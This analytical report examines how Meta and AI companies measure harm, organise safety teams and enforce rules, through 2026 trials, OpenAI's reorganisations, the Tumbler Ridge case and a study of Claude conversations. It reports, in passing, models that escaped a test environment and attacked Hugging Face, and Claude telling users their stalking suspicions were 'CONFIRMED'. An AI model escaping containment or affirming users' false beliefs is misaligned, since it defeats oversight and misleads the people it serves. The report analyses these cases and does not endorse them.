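In late 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts attracted more engagement the closer they came to breaking Facebook's rules. He promised to detect this "borderline" content and show it to fewer people. Such a post may do nearly as much harm as one that barely breaks the rules, but it doesn't count as a violation.

A common measure of success in trust and safety is prevalence, the share of content views that break a company's rules. Ravi Iyer, a speaker in *Scaling Laws*, began his career at Meta in data science, where he and his colleagues counted reports of bullying and views of content that the company later removed as hate speech. He says they could get the numbers fairly low, partly because they had defined the problem themselves. People outside the company kept telling them about harms that the definitions didn't cover. For example,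 someone can stir up hatred of a group by repeatedly posting true stories about crimes by its members.

Iyer, like Béjar, would rather use experience surveys, in which a company or regulator asks users what harm they have encountered, whether or not it broke a rule. If one teenager writes "nice sweater" under another's photo, no reviewer can tell whether it is a compliment or part of a campaign of mockery, but the teenager who receives it usually can.

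A platform can report a tiny prevalence of harmful posts, measured as a share of views, while a large share of its teenagers see one every week. If a million teenagers each view 2,000 posts a week, and 0.05 percent of those views are of posts that break the rules on bullying, prevalence is 1 in 2,000. But the teenagers view 2 billion posts between them, so they see rule-breaking posts a million times a week, an average of once each. How many teenagers see at least one depends on how those views are distributed.

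| Where the million views fall (invented figures) | Teenagers who see at least one | Average for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all teenagers | 632,000 (63%) | 1.6 |
| Evenly on a tenth of teenagers | 100,000 (10%) | 10 |
| Evenly on one teenager in a hundred | 10,000 (1%) | 100 |

In the first row, a teenager's chance of seeing no rule-breaking post in 2,000 views is 0.9995 to the power of 2,000, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of teenagers see at least one. Prevalence is the same in all three rows, but in the third, a small group of children see bullying about 14 times a day. A company that knows only the prevalence can't tell which of these situations it is in.

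Prevalence can also fall without making anyone safer. If the platform adds a feed of harmless videos and the teenagers view twice as many posts, the same million bad views become 0.025 percent of the total. A company may therefore improve its safety figures by getting people to spend more time on its products.

Meta uses another figure with a similar weakness. Its lawyers said in a New Mexico privacy case that the company catches and removes an estimated 99 percent of content that violates its standards, according to Schuettler's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). That percentage excludes content the standards allow and doesn't measure how many people saw a post before Meta removed it.

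Stamos warns that surveys are subjective and sometimes noisy. People who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer. Suppose 5 percent of teenagers had an unwanted sexual approach last week, and 15 percent of them reply to the survey but only 5 percent of the others do. Nearly 14 percent of the replies will then report an approach, almost three times the true rate. Surveys can also miss severe harms that are very rare, since a harm that affects one teenager in 100,000 will usually not appear among 10,000 replies. And because surveys depend on people noticing what has happened to them, they may be bad at detecting slow changes in political opinions or compulsive use.

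Even so, the two methods help with different decisions. A count of violations helps a trust and safety manager decide whether reviewers and detectors are enforcing the rules well enough, but it is little help in deciding whether strangers should be able to message teenagers at all. Iyer favours design changes of that sort, including private accounts by default and limits on how many people a new account can contact. These changes could reduce the number of teenagers who report unwanted contact in surveys while hardly changing the prevalence of violations. A department that writes and enforces rules can clearly use prevalence figures, but it may have little use for a survey whose results call for a different department to redesign the product.

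Regulators can avoid this problem by running the surveys themselves. Iyer mentions official surveys in Australia and the United Kingdom, and work across several platforms by Thorn, a child protection organisation. These let the public compare companies, and no company executive can block them.

### Lawyers and research on young people

The messages behind the October 2025 Washington ruling describe how Meta's lawyers tried to limit research on harm to teenagers. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that some findings may not have reached senior leaders.

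In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over claims that it hid the harm its platforms did. According to Law360's *'News To Me'*, the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the "litigation exposure risk" for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Mosseri, who was on the witness stand, said "this is all news to me".

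As a witness, Mosseri had good reason to deny that he knew. But if he was telling the truth, the episode suggests that leaders' priorities aren't the only thing that decides what a company tracks. Leaders choose among the problems they hear about, and here the lawyers had removed some of the information before it reached him. The lawyers were able to do this even though the researchers didn't work in their department.

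Lawyers can also keep research out of court by marking it as confidential legal advice. Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial* reports that state attorneys general accused Meta of doing this too freely. They asked the judge to make Meta check every document it had withheld on these grounds, because it had described the wrong legal standard in at least one. A federal judge in California later ordered the company to check 300 documents again. According to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, lawyers for the people suing Meta told the judge that Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand used to log such documents, were proof of a "culture of privilege abuse". Neither the order nor the joke on the hats, which is weaker evidence, establishes that Meta withheld anything improperly.

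Other documents concern Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to declining mental health. Law360 reports that Meta set an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him, at a time when it was also turning down employees' proposals to study teenagers' health. Meta may have had honest scientific objections to Haidt's work, but the best way to answer him would have been with good evidence of its own, which staff had offered to collect.

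Meta denies designing its products to addict young people and says it has worked to make them safe. Mosseri defended the company's record on child safety and privacy at the Oakland trial (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

### What the trials decided

The first verdicts came on two consecutive days in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, and a judge added $567 million in August, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

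Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers just before and during jury selection, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits against social media companies remain.

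The Oakland trial lasted less than ten days. Meta settled with nearly every state before Zuckerberg could testify, and admitted no wrongdoing. Press reports put the total at $17 billion or $18 billion, but only about $12 billion is certain. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta owes the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and payments. Because the case ended early, no jury decided whether Meta had hidden from the public what it knew.

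New Mexico won far more in a separate case about Facebook's promises to its users. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and the company says it will appeal. Reports differ on what the judgment covers. Hendricks includes misleading statements about misinformation and hate speech, while Schuettler writes that jurors rejected the claims about removing harmful content. The judge found that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. In this case the company had the information, but the executives who spoke in public didn't act on it.

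The settlement with the states could change what Meta has to measure. The company must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy, limit teenagers' use at night, and hide like counts from them by default. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, though it doesn't otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

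The auditor's main task is to check whether Meta carries out the agreed changes, which is easier than finding out whether teenagers are better off. Béjar warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, thinks it is important that someone independent will check Meta's statements. But he said the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

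## Where do the leading AI companies put their safety teams?

OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. Anthropic divides safety work among several teams and requires one officer to approve the most important decisions. Microsoft has a central office and also relies on responsible AI "champions" inside its product groups. These arrangements can change within months. OpenAI has closed or reorganised several safety teams since 2024. After changes like these, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has stopped tracking a risk or only given it to someone else.

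### OpenAI's teams before the merger

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture.

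Other researchers left the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By August only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo didn't think those who left had coordinated their exits, which he attributed to "people sort of individually giving up".

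In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, but its work seems to have been quite different. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Promoting that mission doesn't require experiments on whether a model obeys its operators.

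The AGI Readiness team closed the next month, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said that some of its work would pass to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the other staff were going. If a team's expertise affects what it measures, Chatterji will probably pay more attention to jobs and productivity than the readiness team did. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which staff and projects went where.

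Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. In early 2026 OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

Johannes Heidecke had been OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024. His work covered model alignment, reward systems that use written rules to train a model, and tests under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run that team.

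### The July 2026 merger

WIRED reported on July 10, 2026 that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation of the safety and research teams. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the small newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen, which is consistent with his announcing the change.

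Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web think a team inside research has less power to delay a product. Chen also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. The safety teams therefore had less time for each model when their reporting line changed.

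The July merger may have partly returned OpenAI to an arrangement it had already tried. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

The merger is weak evidence about whether the reporting line affects what a company measures, because too much else happened at once. Although the chief executive stayed, the head of safety systems left, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while dealing with the discovery that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On August 18 it also said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI measures different risks in 2027, it will be hard to show that Glaese's promotion was the reason.

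### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web based its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on that report. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The site added the denial to its article on August 18 and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report as of that date.

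The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that the company divides safety work by subject. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web treats this division as undisputed, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

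OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team. OpenAI's published denial doesn't say who runs Preparedness below Jain, or whether anyone does. According to The Next Web, Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved, after about five months in charge, to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. If nobody replaced him, both accounts could be nearly right. OpenAI may be counting three leaders under one executive as a team, while the Financial Times may mean a team with its own head.

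The difference could affect which risks get attention. The head of a single team can compare a biological threat with a cyber threat and move people between them. A leader who works only on cyber has a reason to ask for more cyber staff, and Jain has to weigh such requests alongside her other duties. The Next Web's original article said that no single team now held "the whole picture". Jain may hold it, but OpenAI first named her as the person responsible when it issued the denial.

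The three subjects also match the Tracked Categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the capabilities that the company measures at every covered release and prepares safeguards for. This match makes it clear who should act on a listed risk, but an unlisted harm may have no one responsible for it, as in a trust and safety team divided by type of abuse.

In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the framework's Critical threshold. If the Financial Times has its dates right, the procedure worked within days of the team's closure. This is only weak evidence about the effect of closing the team, because the same specialists were still at the company and may have done much of the testing in July. A harder test would come a year later, after some of them had left and been replaced by people who had never worked as one team.

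OpenAI called the change streamlining, The Next Web reports. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the main ChatGPT business, and the company had closed Sora, its video app. This would fit the view that leaders' priorities determine the organisation chart, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders saw Preparedness as a side quest. The site also gives a more favourable explanation, that specialists may find it easier to get their warnings acted on if they work beside the engineers.

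### The departures of safety leaders

Several people with senior safety roles left OpenAI in the second half of 2026. According to Gizmodo, Achiam resigned four days before it reported Heidecke's exit. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said she was leading the Safety Advisory Group. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

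People outside the safety teams were leaving too. Axios lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, who stepped down for health reasons. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left during the year, according to The Next Web. One person told Axios that others saw the exits as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. With so many departures, the loss of four safety leaders doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was pushing safety aside.

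David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

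If Robinson is right that launches come too fast, changing who safety staff report to is unlikely to fix the problem. They will be short of time whether they report to the head of research or to the chief executive. Leike made a similar complaint in 2024, when the safety teams had a different structure. Both men had left the company by the time they spoke, though, and employees who thought it was careful enough had less reason to write about it.

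### Anthropic

Besides Safeguards and Alignment Science, Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and researchers who study how AI affects society.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its frontier safety framework, and deals only with catastrophic risks. It leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and to its research on social effects. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It sets out four thresholds:

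- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need.
- **Misaligned AI in important settings.** A model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage which makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
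- **Automated research.** A model could do the work of a large, first-rate research team, or speed it up dramatically. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

None of these thresholds in Anthropic's framework is specifically about cyberattacks, although OpenAI slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic can still restrict hacking under its usage policy, so people there may work on the risk. Two companies with similar research teams can therefore give the same risk a different place in their formal rules. The reporting line is unlikely to explain this difference, because the framework applies to the whole company.

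Job advertisements can reveal work that a company's safety policy leaves out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 Anthropic was hiring analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The company's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones, so someone who read only the policy would underestimate the range of harms that staff look for. The advertisement, however, doesn't describe what happens when an analyst finds something.

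Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment, the possibility that a model might act against the company's intentions in an important setting. These pages also describe how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of models. Misalignment risks would be hard to find in ordinary users' complaints and flagged conversations, because much of the danger arises before a model reaches those users.

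The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports that someone has broken the policy. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for whose view prevails if they disagree.

In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders of the company. A co-founder can probably stand up to a chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager could. But an officer who also leads the company's science may have to judge projects he helped start, which would make him less independent. The current policy describes the post but doesn't name its holder.

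Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on October 26, describes who has power above these teams. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. If he is right, the founders' concern about catastrophic risk matters more to Anthropic's safety teams than the trust does, at least while enough of the founders remain.

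### Microsoft, Meta, Google and xAI

Through its Sensitive Uses programme, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI covers harms to individuals that Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk leaves to other staff.

SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A new owner can change who is at the top of a company's reporting lines without moving any teams. Where xAI's safety staff sit is unconfirmed, as are the current reporting lines at Google, Google DeepMind and Meta. The history of Facebook's Responsible AI team doesn't establish who is now responsible for the safety of Meta's AI models.

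### Headcounts and job titles

The number of safety staff is an unreliable way to judge a company because it depends on who is counted. Kokotajlo counted people working on AGI safety, and his figure fell by almost half. Suppose a company starts a year with 30 such people and 40 who build misuse detectors, and ends it with 16 and 80. It could truthfully announce that its safety staff had grown from 70 to 96, even though work on its most severe risks had shrunk.

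The time a safety team can spend on each launch also depends on how many launches it reviews. Twenty people reviewing five launches a year can give each one 48 months of staff time, but only 20 months if there are 12 launches. Headcount alone wouldn't show this drop, and Chen's memo suggests that OpenAI's safety staff have faced this kind of pressure. Computing power can be another limit, since researchers can't test a large model thoroughly without it. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment was therefore more informative than a staff number, though it doesn't show how much the team received.

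Titles can be even less helpful. Bakalar was head of ethics, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that she was said to be OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Achiam was given a more senior-sounding title when he lost his team. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness process, but the group only advises.

A written duty to approve a release, like the one Anthropic's officer has, is better evidence of authority. A record of someone using that power against the wishes of senior colleagues would be better still. OpenAI's slowdown in August shows that someone there could hold back a model, but the company had not said who made the decision by the time of The Next Web's report.

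The table below shows where companies' safety teams sat on the dates given. It leaves out Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because their current reporting lines are unconfirmed.

| Company | Team or post | Executive it answers to | Main risks in its remit | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety systems | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Alignment and dangerous capabilities (remit under Heidecke) | WIRED and The Next Web, July 2026 |
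| OpenAI | Research leaders for Preparedness subjects; whether they form one team is disputed | Saachi Jain, head of safety | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement | The Next Web, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; the framework doesn't name its members | Company leaders, who can reject its advice | Severe risks under the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, April 2025 |
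| Anthropic | Safeguards | Unconfirmed | Misuse and violations of the usage policy | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Unconfirmed | Models that deceive or act against instructions | Anthropic, undated |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Unconfirmed | Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, undated |
| Anthropic | Societal impacts research | Unconfirmed | Social effects outside the catastrophic risk policy | Anthropic, July 2026 |
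| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Superior unconfirmed; approves Risk Reports with the chief executive | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Unconfirmed | Harm to rights, health, legal status or life opportunities | Microsoft, 2026 |

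## What does a trust and safety department see, and what does it miss?

A trust and safety department works mainly from records of what users do, so it can discover kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test for before release. But its statistics include only harms that a rule covers and a detector finds.

### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Suppose a man spends an evening asking ChatGPT how to get a gun past the security desk at his old workplace. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what should happen next. The company's usage policies prohibit violence and threats, and automated systems search for signs of a violation using tools such as classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. If one of these systems flags the man, a trained reviewer reads the exchange in context and looks for patterns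 in his earlier behaviour.

The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it for closer investigation. For a serious violation, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately and may ban the man's other accounts. He can appeal. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against a set of criteria. The company tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, but only the company and the user know about most bans.

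The number of bans depends on the detectors and reviewers as well as on the users. Suppose 1,000 people plan violence with a chatbot in a month, the detector flags 600 of them, and the company bans the 480 whom reviewers confirm. If engineers improve the detector so that it flags 900, and reviewers confirm the same proportion, the company will ban 720 people, or 50% more, even though the number planning violence hasn't changed. Having too few reviewers would reduce the number of bans. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

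Some users come to harm without doing anything a reviewer would call a violation. Fortune (2025) describes a ChatGPT user named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness but spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks, until a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free. The prohibited uses in OpenAI's account of its enforcement don't include a person losing touch with reality, so a reviewer looking for violations could have read Brooks's messages and closed the case.

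### Which harms the companies looked for

For some time OpenAI didn't know how common such conversations were. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

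OpenAI already had the conversations, but its investigators were searching them for other things. Their assignment explains the gap in what the company measured better than access to data does, although privacy rules may also have limited what they could read.

OpenAI is similarly selective about which harms it counts in public. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, between January and June 2026. The page also counts government requests for user data, including 146 for the content of conversations. The child safety figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI explains in an earlier report on the first half of 2025, it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content, so the total doesn't give the number of offenders or victims.

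AI companies also publish reports on misuse, which are mostly case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more engaging and more like a native speaker's. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Other companies can learn what to look for from these cases. But the reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because investigators choose which cases to publish and can't include networks they never noticed.

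### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of distress that the company's investigators had not originally looked for. The last column below converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites as a minimum.

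| Possible signs in the chats | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In a school of 2,000 pupils, 0.15 percent is three children, and a counsellor could meet them all in a morning. ChatGPT has as many users as 400,000 such schools, so the same share of its users is 1.2 million people.

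The three rows can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of sign, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week. The number of people affected over a year also can't be calculated from a weekly figure. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be 62 million.

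To make the estimates, OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation and how the model should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and automated tools searched for matching conversations. The company warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector makes many mistakes among the large number of people who don't have them. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it will flag about 1,630 people, most of them by mistake. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the total falls to about 730, so a small change in the detector more than halves the apparent size of the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept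 some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but it doesn't give the error rates readers would need to correct its estimates.

The estimates also don't measure how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Many of these users would have been suicidal or manic without it, and some may have turned to it for help. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same users over time.

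OpenAI also measured how its model responded to these users. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then its default model, had made responses that fell short of the company's own standards 65 to 80 percent less common. The clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Defining these harms well enough to count them also let staff test for them before a release, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

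### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

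On February 10, 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the owner of the banned account, who died at the scene, as the suspect.

OpenAI's rule at the time allowed a police referral only for a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the leaders may have applied "imminent" correctly. But the rule was badly suited to a person who might be dangerous but hadn't mentioned a date.

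By the usual measures of trust and safety, OpenAI had handled the account successfully. A rule covered the behaviour, a detector found it, people reviewed it and the company closed the account. In a tally of banned accounts, this one would have counted the same as a spammer's. The worried employees had the information they needed to raise the alarm, but the decision belonged to the company's leaders.

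A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The Journal reports that local police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. The suspect had also made a game on the online platform Roblox that simulated a mass shooting. Nobody had combined what the police knew about the guns with what OpenAI knew about the chats.

The ban didn't keep the suspect off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the police had released the suspect's name.

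O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a time. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automated flags.

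It isn't clear when the criteria changed. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it began refining them with outside experts "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked for exact dates. If the looser criteria were in effect before the shooting, nobody had applied them to this account, which OpenAI had already closed. Canada's AI minister said the company would review cases it had flagged earlier, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

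In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities, Fortune (2026) reports. British Columbia has since sued the company for not doing so, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

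OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria made much difference. It would also help to know how many cases staff considered and how many of the referred users the police thought dangerous. A company that refers too many people will send officers to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers, and OpenAI says it weighs the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

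According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027. The company will also restrict practical information about weapons for users under 18. Rijo notes that this includes teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. Such a restriction relies less on a reviewer's ability to guess what someone will do eight months later.

### Harm that breaks no rule

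*Who's in Charge?* examines a type of harm that enforcement teams seldom count. Its four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

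In one group of conversations, Claude told users who believed they were being stalked or watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In another, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word, sometimes across more than 50 exchanges. The users had asked for these answers, which contained nothing that a classifier for spam or violence is meant to flag.

The researchers used a small Claude model to remove irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. This step also removed users with malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think an AI should empower them. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe, and a privacy tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and summarised them. The study therefore covered almost exactly the conversations that an enforcement team ignores, because such a team looks for malicious users.

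About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076 percent, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076 percent rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

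The 0.076 percent and OpenAI's 0.07 percent measure different things, although the figures are close. OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured the share of conversations in which the AI's answers could mislead someone.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A company that looked only at the overall average could therefore miss a fairly common problem among people who ask for personal advice.

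The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018 percent, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Often they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

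Most of the users with false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain, and an experience survey might miss them too. User ratings could even be misleading. In a separate set that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

Claude did the rating in this study, so the results call for some caution. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "severe" counts as within one level even if the human chose "moderate", so the reported rates of severe cases could be too high or too low. The study also looked at conversations one at a time, so it can't show what happens to someone who returns to the chatbot every night for a year.

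The week that Sharma and colleagues studied fell within the six months in which Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. The same users' conversations can supply both kinds of figure, and a company that published only the bans would leave out harms to people who broke no rules. Sharma and colleagues don't say which department the Anthropic researchers among them belonged to, so readers can't tell from the paper whether a trust and safety team would have asked the same question.

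### What users' conversations can't show

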